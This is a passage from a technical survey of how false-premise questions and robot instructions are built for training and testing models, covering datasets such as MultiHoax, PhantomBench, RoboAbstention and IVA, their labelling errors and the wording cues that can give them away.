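The questions differ only in one name, and the second has a false premise if Kapoor and Khan are not related. A person has to check this, because Wikidata records the relations that hold but seldom records that two people are unrelated. In one set of 1,953 candidate pairs from 21 relations, this check removed about 40%, leaving 1,165. The set is intended only for testing, not training, because a mislabelled pair could teach a model a falsehood.

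A model can't tell from the template alone whether a premise is false, because the template occurs equally often with true and false premises. It might be able to tell from a single name, such as Edison's in FalseQA, unless each name appears in both kinds of question. Even then, a model could still guess from how often two names appear together in print, since "Zuckerberg" appears with "Facebook" far more often than with "Google".

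### Chaining several facts

Familiarity is less useful when a reader must combine facts to find the false premise. For example, the question "Which film by the director of *Jaws* won the Palme d'Or in 1976?" has a false premise because Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, while Martin Scorsese directed that year's winner, *Taxi Driver*.

*MultiHoax* (2025) contains 700 false-premise questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, drafted them from facts in Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the false premise implicit and not obvious. When a question compares several things, for example, none of them meets the condition. An expert then selected and corrected the drafts. One question assumes that a new Humanistic Buddhist organisation arose in Beijing in the 2000s to revive Vajrayana Buddhism. Each part of this premise is plausible, which makes it hard to spot and also hard to label as false,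 since such an organisation could have existed without being mentioned in Wikipedia.

MultiHoax is a multiple-choice test in which the correct option is always "I do not know", so a model that always chooses it scores 100%. The option also fails to distinguish a false premise from missing information, since someone who knows that an organisation named in a question never existed could say so.

Swapping a name in an existing question can create a false premise, and the original question then serves as the sound counterpart that MultiHoax lacks. The project that produced the Wikidata pairs also did this with questions that need two Wikipedia articles, replacing the name of a relevant article's subject with a similar one. People then removed pairs whose altered question was nonsensical or had no false premise, which left 647 of 893 pairs.

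### Letting a language model write the premises

For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 ordinary tasks containing false premises, such as "Discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019." Claude wrote them in batches of five to ten. The prompt for each batch contained definitions of seven kinds of error, a list of 21 topics and, to avoid repetition, a summary of everything written so far. Extra batches covered kinds of error and topics that had too few examples.

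| Kind of error | Premises with this label | An example of what the request assumes |
|---|---|---|
| False attribution | 88 | Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity |
| False event | 83 | OpenAI and Anthropic merged in 2024 |
| False timeline | 69 | OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019 |
| False data | 65 | GPT-4 has 10 trillion parameters |
| False causation | 62 | Bitcoin passed $200,000 in 2024 because of interest-rate cuts |
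| False identity | 48 | Elon Musk is the president of Stanford University |
| Fictional versions | 39 | Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5 exist |

The counts add up to more than 300 because a premise can have several labels. After a program removed near-duplicates, the team checked that each premise contained a verifiable error, that the request sounded natural and that the explanation identified the error.

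It can be hard to establish that a premise is false. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count when it released the model, so a reviewer could not look up the figure. The premise that Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5 exist stops being false once Google and OpenAI release models with those names. A question might also say that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity and ask for a summary of his Nobel lecture. The prize was for the photoelectric effect, but the lecture, which he gave in 1923, was about relativity. A good reply would correct the reason for the prize and still summarise the lecture.

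The Einstein premise has an advantage over FalseQA's walking fish because a model cannot reject it for an unusual combination of words, since "Einstein", "Nobel Prize" and "relativity" often appear together.

Chen and colleagues tested each false premise on its own and again with added context, such as "I'm a grad student", a word limit and "no disclaimers needed". These pairs isolate the effect of the context, which stopped models from correcting 19% to 90% of the errors they had corrected without it. But every request in the set contains a false premise, so a model that objected to all of them would get a perfect score.

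Another way to ensure that a premise is false is to invent the events it refers to. *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark about fictional news events, uses a language model to rewrite questions so that each contains exactly one false premise. The premise has to be easy to miss and incompatible with the evidence, and the model must also output the sentence that the premise contradicts. Because the invented articles determine what happened, a later release or an obscure web page cannot make the premise true.

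A model also cannot have read about invented events beforehand, so it has to compare the question with the articles instead of relying on memory. Researchers can withhold the articles to test whether a question's wording reveals the false premise. However, real users rarely ask about events that a language model made up, and a model that can check a question against an article may not check it against its own memory when no article is provided.

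### Inventing things that do not exist

The FalseQA question about the sun's eyes gives a real object a feature it lacks. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) instead uses questions about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen recombined real names to make 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works, 62,411 in total.

For the terms, a program joined pieces of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with the result, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For the other names, it combined a common phrase such as "Methods in" with a rarer one such as "Intelligent Human". It checked each name in four capitalisations and discarded any with an exact match in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

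Templates turn the invented names into questions. "When was 'X' first introduced?" assumes that X exists, whereas "Is there anything called 'X'?" does not. On average, the six main models treated the invented name as real in 33% of questions about its meaning and 16% of questions about its existence.

An exact-match search shows only that the string does not occur in the collection. What the phrase describes may exist under another name, or the phrase may make sense anyway. Levamisole, for example, is a real drug, and a doctor would probably take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by it. Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as a hallucination, so they would count this sensible reading as one too.

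Other names are obviously invented, such as "Hama Battle of Fort". Two people who rated samples found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, and the invented event and place names equally plausible but less specific. The likely cue to a false premise in this dataset is an unfamiliar name. A model trained to decline whenever it did not recognise a name would do well on PhantomBench, but it would also decline questions about rare diseases. Among the models that Jung and Gonen tested, those that most often declined questions about invented names also tended to decline questions about real ones relatively often.

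### Removing a fact or adding one

Editing an existing problem takes even less work. For example, the original problem might be "Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" A program could delete the number 12, which makes the question unanswerable, or it could keep the problem and add an invented detail to the question: "Given that each apple weighs 150 grams, how much do the remaining apples weigh?" Madiraju's arithmetic problems are of this second kind.

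If no other sentence supplies the missing number, the developer can be sure that the text does not support an answer, but neither edit makes a premise false in the ordinary sense.

The original problem serves as the sound version of the edited one, so the developer does not need to write another. However, the edits can leave traces that reveal which questions are faulty. Deleting a number may leave a gap in the sentence. A model may also learn to treat any question containing "given that" as faulty, unless the developer also writes sound questions with that phrase.

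People deliberately wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset for training and testing, as Yu and colleagues point out, rather than creating them by deletion. This avoids the gaps that a program leaves, but a model might learn to recognise the writing style.

### Getting the examples into training mixtures

Most of these datasets are only for testing models. *Tulu 3* is the clearest case of an openly documented instruction-tuning mixture that includes false presuppositions, which it gets from CoCoNot, a dataset by Brahman and colleagues (2024). CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply fulfil, including requests with false presuppositions and unsafe requests. It also has a contrast set of similar-looking requests that the model should fulfil.

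*Tulu 3* (2024) documents how a family of open models was trained, including the number of prompts from each source. CoCoNot supplies 10,983 of the 939,344 prompts for instruction tuning, or 1.2%. That count includes CoCoNot's other kinds of request, so false presuppositions make up a smaller share. CoCoNot supplies the same number of prompts for preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from comparisons of better and worse replies.

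*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-tuning mixture includes neither CoCoNot's contrast set nor its preference set. The model is still trained on hundreds of thousands of ordinary requests that it should fulfil. But these differ from CoCoNot's faulty requests in topic and style as well as in their premises, so a model could learn to tell them apart without checking the premises.

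Several later projects reuse all or part of the Tulu 3 mixture. *DynamixSFT* (2025) and *CausalMix* (2026) use it to study how much of each source to include. *Puro-2B* (2026) trains a small model on a smaller version, with CoCoNot among the safety data that make up a tenth of the training tokens. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which presents models for Egyptian Arabic, also links to CoCoNot as a source for its mixture. These projects use CoCoNot because Tulu 3 included it, so their number is weak evidence that developers independently found it useful.

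FalseQA can enter a model's training data indirectly through UltraFeedback, which includes FalseQA among its sources and supplies 41,635 prompts for *Tulu 3*'s preference tuning. Researchers who test a model on FalseQA should therefore check whether the model's training data included UltraFeedback.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Naturalness | Basis for calling the premise false | Human work | What the words may give away | Use |
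|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand (FalseQA) | Low | Obvious to the annotator | High | Odd combinations of words | Training and testing |
| Collecting real questions (CREPE) | High | Most upvoted comment | High | Topic and phrasing | Training and testing |
| Swapping names (Wikidata pairs) | Fairly low | A person checks each pair | Moderate | Names that rarely occur together | Testing |
| Chaining facts (MultiHoax) | Low | Wikipedia and an expert | Moderate | The right option never changes | Testing |
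| Model-written tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Moderate | Individual review | Moderate | Every premise is false | Testing |
| Invented news (NeoQA) | Low | The invented articles | Low | Testable by withholding the articles | Testing |
| Invented names (PhantomBench) | Low | No match in a large corpus | Very low | Unfamiliar names | Testing |
| Removing or adding a fact | Varies | None: the text merely lacks support | Very low | Gaps or stock phrases | Testing, in Madiraju's case |

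The more natural a false-premise question is, the harder it tends to be to confirm that its premise is false. People ask real questions with false premises because they don't know the premises are false, and the annotator may not know either. The premises that are easiest to confirm as false are either so obviously false that few people would assume them or part of a world that the developer invented.

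For training, the better compromise is probably to pair a familiar-sounding false premise, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, with a true one that uses the same words. The datasets in use fall short of this. FalseQA pairs its false premises with true ones, but the false ones are obvious by design. CREPE's false premises are subtle, but its questions with true premises are about other things. CoCoNot includes contrasting requests, but Tulu 3's instruction-tuning mixture leaves them out.

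## How false-premise instructions are generated for images and robot scenes

Whether "Bring me the red mug" has a false premise depends on whether the kitchen contains a red mug, whereas the premise that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity is false regardless of the scene. A developer can therefore label the mug request only with a record of what each kitchen contains. This record may consist of human-written captions, an object detector's output, a VLM's description of a photo, or a simulator's object list.

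Developers usually assume that anything missing from the record of a scene is also missing from the scene. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, and it fails when the record is incomplete. If an annotator overlooks a visible mug behind a kettle, the training data will teach a model to deny that the mug exists.

Most datasets of this kind also pair each scene with an instruction whose premise is true, so a model cannot infer the right response from the scene alone, though it often can from the instruction's wording alone.

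### Starting from captions and phrases that people wrote

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write LRV-Instruction, a set of more than 400,000 instructions about images, some sound and some misleading. GPT-4 received text descriptions of the images, not the images themselves. The descriptions came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and captioned regions, typically about 21 per image. One prompt lists an orange bucket on the ground, a man in an orange shirt and a group of green chairs, each with its position and size.

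The prompts for misleading instructions asked for six at a time, with a reason for each. The instructions fall into three categories:

- The instruction mentions an object, activity, attribute or interaction that the picture lacks, such as a hot-air balloon.
- The instruction gives a real object the wrong attributes. For example, the picture contains a woman, but she is not wearing the pink shirt and blue trousers that the instruction mentions.
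- The instruction contains a false fact. GPT-4 changes a name, an event or a keyword in a caption, then writes a question about it and an answer that gives the correct fact.

Liu and colleagues deleted answers longer than 30 words and examples that mentioned a "given caption" or a "bounding box description", since a user would have supplied neither. They also deleted instructions about facial expressions, because Visual Genome's captions do not cover them. Deleting such instructions is sensible, but it works only for gaps in the captions that the developer knows about. The objects GPT-4 invented include birds in the sky, and a photograph with 21 captioned regions could easily contain birds that nobody captioned.

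Ten expert annotators checked 500 random examples. They judged 91% of the instructions appropriate for the image and 85% of the answers acceptable. If the sample is representative, about 60,000 answers in the full dataset would be unacceptable. The percentages cover both sound and misleading instructions, so they don't show how often a supposedly absent object was actually in the picture.

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the human captions with captions from a model called GRiT, using only images in which it detected at least 15 objects. This removes the need for human annotation and allows far more images to be used, but anything GRiT misses is treated as absent.

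Editing an instruction for clarity can also remove its false premise. While preparing their test set, Liu and colleagues found an instruction to observe a "beautiful rainbow-colored sign" reading "Le Louvre", followed by "You won't miss it!" They changed it to ask whether the model could observe such a sign in the image. The new version no longer assumes that the sign is there, so it can't have a false premise about the sign.

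*See, Say, and Segment* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2023) covers false premises in segmentation, in which a model marks the part of an image that a phrase describes. The true phrases, such as "a cat on the chair", came from existing datasets, the RefCOCO family. GPT-3.5-turbo changed only one element of each phrase (the object, an adjective or a relation) to produce false ones such as "a cat under the chair" or "a dog on the chair". Across three datasets, this gave about 361,000 false phrases alongside 379,000 true ones. The original phrase also serves as the correction the model should offer.

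An earlier dataset, R-RefCOCO, used random replacements, which produced phrases such as "a pizza on the chair". Such a phrase is almost certainly false, but few people would say it, and it does not suggest what the speaker meant. "A dog on the chair" is a more realistic mistake that a model can correct.

The realistic version is also more likely to be true by accident. The only cleaning Wu and colleagues describe made sure that a program could parse GPT-3.5-turbo's replies, which does not establish that the new phrases are false. The risk is greatest for words such as "left" and "right". RefCOCO's phrases are meant to distinguish an object from similar ones nearby, so if "the man on the left" is changed to "the man on the right", the new phrase may correctly describe the other man.

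Wu and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on these phrases could learn to "correct" them by changing "left" to "right" without analysing the image. They therefore trained on a mixture of 70% their own data, 20% ordinary questions about images and 10% R-RefCOCO, whose random replacements teach the model to reject a phrase without suggesting an alternative. From their own data, they used nine true phrases for every false one, although the dataset contains nearly equal numbers of each. A model could therefore ignore the image, always mark an object, and still choose correctly between marking and objecting for 90% of these phrases.

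### Searching the room for the replacement

A detector can test whether the new object is really missing, which reduces the dependence on what annotators happened to list. *VLN-NF* does this for scanned buildings, where an agent moves between fixed viewpoints and sees a panorama at each one. The original instructions come from REVERIE, a navigation dataset that asks the agent to find an object in a particular room. Each false instruction is the result of a loop:

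1. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the instruction, its target object and a list of objects known to be in the room. It picks a plausible target of a type not on the list and changes the verb if necessary.
2. GLIP, a detector that looks for whatever object one names, searches every panorama of the room.
3. If GLIP finds the new object in any view with a confidence of at least 0.7, the program blacklists that object and GPT-3.5-turbo tries another.
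4. If GLIP finds nothing, the program keeps the new instruction and pairs it with the original.

One of the original instructions tells the agent to go to the laundry room off the garage and turn off the exhaust fan. The list of objects in that room includes a washing machine, a dryer, a sink, a plant and some exercise equipment. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the request to "sit on the stool", and a stool is not on the list. GLIP detected no stool, so the original and changed instructions entered the dataset as a pair. Both use the same building, starting point and room, so an agent can't tell from the surroundings which one is faulty.

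If GLIP reports a stool that isn't there, the program just tries another object, but if GLIP misses a real stool, the dataset gets a false label. This is a reason to set the threshold below 0.7, since a half-hidden stool that GLIP detects with a confidence of 0.5 currently counts as absent. A lower threshold would also reject more objects that are in fact absent, but a language model can easily suggest others.

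To estimate the error rate, annotators checked a random 5% of the data. They used the name of each new object and all the panoramas of the room, and found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but 5% of the 3,314 pairs is only about 166, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The annotators could also check only what the panoramas show. A stool inside a cupboard would count as absent, although that hardly matters for an agent that cannot open cupboards.

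Only 45% of REVERIE's episodes made it through the process, leaving 2,362 pairs for training and 952 for testing. Some dropped out because GLIP kept finding the proposed objects, some because the instruction had no well-defined target, and others because the developers could not construct a suitable search. Each episode needed a search because the data should teach an agent to search the room before reporting that an object, such as a stool, is missing.

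If the instruction mentions a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the example route visits the viewpoints from which the original object was visible, in the order that makes the route shortest. Otherwise, it repeatedly moves to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects. The program discards the episode if such a route would reveal less than 85% of the room's annotated objects.

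### Describing the scene and applying rules

Yeke and colleagues divided the work differently for RoboAbstention, using a VLM only to describe each scene. Fixed rules then determine what would be wrong to ask for, and templates supply the sentences. They chose this method because they consider language models unreliable at enforcing spatial constraints and the conditions that define each category. This also lets anyone trace an instruction back to the line of the description that produced it.

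The images came from five datasets, 250 from each. For each image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in a form listing the visible objects with their colour, material, size, state and location, and whether a robot could move them. States came from a short list that included open, closed, on, off, full and empty. Claude also had to name objects that were clearly absent and would be surprising in that kind of scene.

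The rules then searched the form for suitable material:

| Category | What the rule looks for | Example | Templates | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | An object listed as absent and surprising | "Give me the rubber duck" | 21 | 1,250 |
| Ambiguous referent | Several objects that fit one description | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | 27 | 420 |
| Subjective intent | Similar objects that differ visibly | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 23 | 242 |
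| Underspecified intent | An object or place that the instruction can leave unnamed | "Move that over there" | 30 | 1,246 |
| Physical infeasibility | An object in a larger size class than a container | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 5 | 50 |
| Missing capability | An object associated with a sense the robot lacks | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 45 | 1,067 |
| Contradiction | An object or place to attach incompatible demands to | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 14 | 837 |
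| False premise | An object already in the requested state | "Turn off the monitor" | 6 | 957 |

The pipeline can produce many instructions per image, so Yeke and colleagues kept only one for each category the scene allowed. All 1,250 images yielded an instruction about an object that wasn't there, but only 50 yielded one about an object too large for a container in view.

If this pipeline received a photograph of the laundry room from the navigation dataset, Claude might describe the washing machine as closed and list a red stapler as an object that would be surprising there. The rules and templates could then produce the instructions "Close the washing machine" and "Give me the red stapler".

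The stapler is very unlikely to be a labelling error, because Claude chose something that does not belong in a laundry room. For the same reason, a model could guess that the request is faulty without looking. The navigation dataset uses a stool, which a laundry room might well contain, so both the agent and the developer have to look for it to know whether the request is faulty.

"Close the washing machine" depends on a finer visual judgement. If the door is slightly ajar and Claude records it as closed, the benchmark will penalise a robot for following a sensible instruction. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the description carry over to the labels, and that their method still needs human validation. They built RoboAbstention for testing, where a wrong label distorts a score, but the same label in training data would teach a model to disregard what the image shows.

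### Using scenes whose contents are known

A simulator avoids most of these errors because it has a complete list of the objects in the scene. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built the RAMA dataset using CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm works at a desk. RAMA contains 14,412 defective instructions, of which 159 are for testing.

A program took the instructions attached to existing recordings and replaced a word with something that the desk did not offer. For example, "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block". Song and colleagues used this method for four kinds of defect:

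- visual: a colour, texture or surface that nothing in the scene has (1,472 instructions)
- physical: a shape or size that nothing in the scene has (1,320)
- semantic: an object that is not there (1,245)
- motion: a movement that the arm cannot make (782)

They expanded this set with synonyms and added 7,313 instructions in which the program had replaced several words. GPT-4o wrote the other two kinds: unsafe requests (1,110) and irrelevant or nonsensical requests (1,170). About half of the instructions in the dataset therefore have several replaced words, which should make them easier to recognise than those with one.

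Each defective instruction is paired with camera images from an existing recording and a template reply. For a valid request, the reply is "Sure, I will", followed by the request and a signal to act. For a defective one, it is "Sorry, I can not", followed by the request and a signal to reject it. The reply does not identify the fault, so a model can answer correctly about the orange block without recognising that the colour is the problem.

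Yang and colleagues made the negative examples for Leap-VLA by pairing episodes from LIBERO's Goal suite with existing instructions from other LIBERO suites. A program kept a pairing only if the instruction mentioned at least one object missing from the simulator's object list. The target action was zero movement throughout. The resulting 240 episodes covered 27 instructions and 120 combinations of instruction and scene, and made up 23% of the examples the model processed in fine-tuning.

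To train the component that judges whether the instruction matches the scene, Yang and colleagues also had a VLM describe selected frames. The VLM described what was in the picture regardless of the instruction, so the missing object never appeared in the description. The model can compare the description with the objects in the instruction, which gives it a more specific signal than zero movement does.

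The object list makes gross labelling errors unlikely, but some cases are borderline. All 14 mismatched trials that the retrained component failed to block came from one family of instructions, in which an object was "partially present". A list of names isn't enough to decide whether such an object should count as absent.

The images come from recordings of a robot doing a different task, so many of them presumably show the arm in the middle of a movement. A robot that correctly held still from the beginning would never see those views, so the examples from the start of each episode probably matter most.

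### What the wording still gives away

Even with perfect labels, a model may be able to recognise faulty instructions by their vocabulary. The danger is greater for robots than for chatbots because robot-training data contain so little language. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined five datasets that developers use to train or test VLAs:

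| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | over 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | about 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| Language Table | over 7 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| BridgeData | over 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |

In each of these datasets, distinct instructions make up less than 2% of the total, largely because many recordings share the same command. The small vocabularies matter more than this repetition, which is not a problem in itself. For example, none of the words in "Bring me the red mug" occurs in RT-1. If a developer added that sentence to RT-1 as an example of a request to decline, a model could learn to decline any instruction containing an unfamiliar word.

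Restricting replacements to familiar words does not fully solve the problem, because the dataset also combines those words in only a few ways. In RT-1, robots often pick up bananas but never "move" them, so "Move banana near sponge" is a new combination of familiar words. If new combinations appear only in faulty instructions, a model may learn to refuse this one even when both objects are in front of it. Similarly, Wanna and colleagues found negation in fewer than 1% of commands, so a model could use a phrase such as "without touching it" to detect a contradiction it has not understood.

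RAMA's orange block is a clear example of this weakness. CALVIN's four environments differ in textures and object positions, so a block colour missing from one is presumably missing from all. If so, "orange block" appears only in defective instructions, and a model can reject it every time without using the camera, just as it could reject every request for an elephant if no valid instruction in the dataset asked for one. Putting an orange block in some scenes and asking for it there too would fix this.

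In the navigation dataset, the replacement can be an ordinary target elsewhere, so a stool that is missing from the laundry room may be the target of a sound instruction in another house. *VLN-NF* compares how often each object occurs in REVERIE and in the finished dataset, which allows a rough estimate of how much the names still reveal. The total variation distance, the share of one distribution that would have to move to match the other, is 0.163, compared with 0.033 for the filtering alone.

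When half of the instructions are faulty, the best rule that uses only the object's name is right in a share

½ · (1 + *d*)

of cases, where *d* is the distance between the objects in the sound half and those in the faulty half. If 0.163 is that distance, the rule scores 58%. If the finished dataset in the comparison included both halves, the sound half would have diluted the difference. The distance between the halves would then be about twice as large, and the rule would score about 66%. Either way, names alone are a weak cue. The full sentence may reveal more, because a stool is less usual in a laundry room than in a kitchen and an instruction to sit on something may be rare in the original data.

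The rewriter's style can be another cue. In the navigation dataset, people wrote the sound instructions, and GPT-3.5-turbo was told to change only the target and its verb, which leaves little room for its own style. In LRV-Instruction, GPT-4 had much more freedom. It wrote both the sound and the misleading instructions, but from different prompts, one of which asked it to mislead. Additions such as "You won't miss it!" could signal a false premise if they are more common in the misleading instructions.

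A model can use a template as a cue to a false premise only if sound instructions don't use the same template. RoboAbstention contains 957 false-premise instructions from six templates, or about 160 per template on average. A developer who trained a model on these alongside ordinary robot commands would risk teaching it to refuse six sentence patterns. Yeke and colleagues note that future models may overfit to the benchmark's surface patterns. But the same rules could generate sound counterparts with almost no extra work. For example, if the form lists a monitor as on, "Turn off the monitor" is a reasonable request.

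Yang and colleagues come closest to preventing individual words from signalling a false premise, because a robot can carry out every instruction in some other scene. For example, one instruction in the Goal suite is to open a drawer, and one in another suite is to pick up a tin of soup. The final training data should teach the robot to open the drawer in the Goal scene, to hold still when asked for soup there, and to fetch the soup in the soup's own scene. The robot needs both the words and the scene to get all three right.

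The model could still succeed by memorising which tasks go with which scene, without checking whether there is any soup. To prevent that, the developer would have to include soup in some versions of the Goal scene, so that the same instruction sometimes has a true premise. This is fairly easy in a simulator, although the developer would also need recordings of a robot fetching the soup there.

For any of these datasets, a developer can measure how well the wording predicts whether a premise is false by training a classifier on the instructions alone, as Yu and colleagues did with questions from Reddit.

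Generated instructions also differ from what people say. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of robots completing 15 tasks and asked how they would request the same thing from another person. In the 750 replies, people compressed their requests as tasks got longer, describing a group of objects or a desired result without spelling out each movement. Someone might say "Put the mugs away so I can work here" in a room where there are only plates. The false premise is a small part of a request that otherwise makes sense, and the useful response may be to put away the plates, or at least to offer to. Replacing the target in a short command gives a model little practice with that kind of mistake.

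## A robot model trained on templated false premises: Instruct-Verify-and-Act

A robot model can still learn to question false premises in words when the training examples are made by swapping one object in a short command. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on nine simulated tasks in *Do What?* and called it Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). If a user tells IVA to close a blue safe when there are only jars on the table, it should reply that it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar. IVA objected to nearly every false premise in its test, but the wording of the instructions alone could have been enough to identify all of them.

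### The model underneath

IVA builds on LLARVA, a VLA introduced in *LLARVA* (2024). In LLARVA, CLIP turns the camera picture into numerical features, and Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, processes them together with the prompt. The model outputs everything as text, including numbers. It first outputs a "visual trace", a list of coordinates for the gripper's future path across the picture, and then the next action, as seven joint velocities and a value that opens or closes the gripper.

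Every prompt follows the same template, which contains the robot's name, the type of control, the task, the arm's last five joint positions and a question asking for the next movement. The user's request, such as "open the middle drawer", takes up only a few words of the prompt.

Since LLARVA already produces text, Hsieh and colleagues did not need to add a component for replies. They simply put sentences in the training data where the coordinates and velocities would otherwise go. The loss treats both alike:

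loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the desired output, which may be part of a word or a number. In the published examples, objections begin with "I" and movements begin with "2D visual trace", so the first word determines which of the two the model produces.

Hsieh and colleagues froze the image and language encoders, so training could not improve what CLIP extracts from the picture. They trained the rest of the model with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it, giving W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few parameters. LLARVA uses a single camera image of 128 by 128 pixels, in which a small object covers few pixels. If CLIP's features don't clearly show whether a jar is present, the model can reduce the loss more easily by relying on the words.

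### Two kinds of false premise

The tasks come from RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hsieh and colleagues made two lists of nouns and had a language model rewrite the original instructions with them:

- "In-domain" nouns name things that appear in RLBench scenes, such as a safe, a drawer or a mug. In the jar task, the right reply to "close the blue safe" is that there is no safe in view, followed by a question suggesting the jar.
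- "Out-of-domain" nouns name things that never appear there, such as a sofa, a durian or an elephant. In the drawer task, IVA should answer "open the top elephant" by saying that it couldn't find an elephant, and then stop.

For the in-domain instructions, the researchers made sure the new object was absent from the scene. They also checked 200 randomly chosen instructions of both kinds for grammar and correctness, but do not report how many were wrong.

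These replies are more informative than the "Sorry, I can not" that Song and colleagues used for RAMA, because they name the missing object and may suggest another. But naming the missing object only requires copying a noun from the instruction. IVA also has to learn from the noun alone whether to make a suggestion or stop. Neither the safe nor the elephant is in the picture, so the picture can't show which one calls for a suggestion.

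The boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain instructions is also unclear. Hsieh and colleagues give "open the top chicken" as an out-of-domain instruction, although one of the nine tasks involves a chicken. They count a request about a tree, which IVA answers with "Do you mean jar?", as in-domain, although none of the tasks involves a tree.

In-domain examples continue after the model objects. In one, the user asks the robot to "take the drawer off the grill", and the model asks whether the user means the chicken. The user says yes and repeats the entire prompt with "chicken" in place of "drawer", and the model then outputs a movement. The second prompt contains the complete instruction, so the model doesn't need to refer back to its own suggestion. This example doesn't cover a user who replies only "yes".

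The picture may not show which suggestion is right, either. *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), which defines the set of RLBench tasks that LLARVA's tests adapt, lists both a piece of chicken and a steak in the grill task. Before the arm moves, nothing in the picture shows which one the user wants, so "chicken or steak?" would be the better question. The model instead learns from its training data to guess which noun the original instruction used. IVA still has a perfect in-domain score on this task. Perhaps the test used only one of the two meats, the scoring accepted either, or the arm was already heading for the right one.

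### The training mixture

Hsieh and colleagues used 800 recorded episodes of the robot carrying out each task. About 20% (160) contain out-of-domain false premises, about 65% (520) contain in-domain ones, and the remaining 120 contain none. In episodes with a false premise, the false instruction appears at only 10% of the steps. If episodes are about equally long, 8.5% of the training steps (0.85 × 0.10) contain a false premise.

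An appendix instead describes the mixture as a rewriting of 85% of the original prompts. The share affects how strongly training rewards a model for always acting. Such a model would be right 91.5% of the time if 8.5% of the examples have false premises, but only 15% of the time if 85% do. The project page, *IVA*, supports the lower figure because it applies the 10% to both kinds of false premise.

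IVA's training data contain both true and false instructions for the same task, and often for the same recording. So, unlike in the first version of Leap-VLA, the scene alone does not show which response is right.

### The test and its scores

The test has 25 episodes for each of the nine tasks, with objects in random positions and one fixed random seed per task. Each episode has one true instruction and one with a false premise. When the false premise is out-of-domain, IVA earns a point if it explicitly refuses. When it is in-domain, IVA earns a point for redirecting the request to the right object and nothing for attempting the impossible action. For true instructions, RLBench's success detector checks whether the robot completed the task.

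The baseline is LLARVA trained only on true instructions. The last column below gives the success rates that the original *LLARVA* paper reports for the same nine tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | In-domain false premises detected (%) | Out-of-domain false premises detected (%) | IVA, true instructions (%) | Baseline, true instructions (%) | LLARVA as first published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
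| Meat off grill | 100 | 100 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Open drawer | 100 | 80 | 32 | 40 | 60 |
| Push buttons | 100 | 100 | 36 | 32 | 56 |
| Put money in safe | 100 | 100 | 28 | 40 | 44 |
| Reach and drag | 100 | 100 | 60 | 44 | 52 |
| Slide block | 100 | 100 | 92 | 88 | 100 |
| Sweep to dustpan | 100 | 100 | 88 | 60 | 84 |
| Turn tap | 100 | 80 | 32 | 40 | 56 |
| Close jar | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| **Average** | **100** | **95.6** | **42.7** | **38.7** | **62.2** |

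Hsieh and colleagues report an out-of-domain detection rate of 97.78%, but that is the average over both kinds of false premise. The average for out-of-domain premises alone is 95.6%. They do not say how many false instructions of each kind they used per task, so a score of 80% could mean one error in five trials.

The reported gains also differ between two versions of the abstract. The one in the published paper gives an improvement of 97.56% in detecting false premises and 50.78% in responding to them successfully. The one in the conference's online record, by Hsieh and colleagues, gives 58.89% and 27.89%. The table implies gains of 97.8 and 50.9 percentage points, which nearly match the published paper's figures.

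The baseline scored 0% on detecting false premises because its training never included a reply in words. It learned to output a trace and an action for every prompt, while the scoring gave points only for an objection or a correction. The score therefore doesn't show whether the baseline detected that the safe was missing. Comparing its movements under true and false instructions would have been more informative.

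This also explains most of the second headline figure. The combined score for a task is the average of its scores on false and true instructions, and across all tasks it rises from 19.3% to 70.2%. Of the 50.9-point gain, 48.9 points come from false instructions, on which the baseline could not score, and 2.0 come from true ones. The abstract describes this as a gain in "false-premise scenarios", but the score also includes ordinary tasks. The combined score is also a poor measure of usefulness. IVA scored 50% on the jar task without ever closing a jar, and a program that always objected and suggested the task's usual object would score 50% on every task, more than twice the baseline's average.

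### Did ordinary performance suffer?

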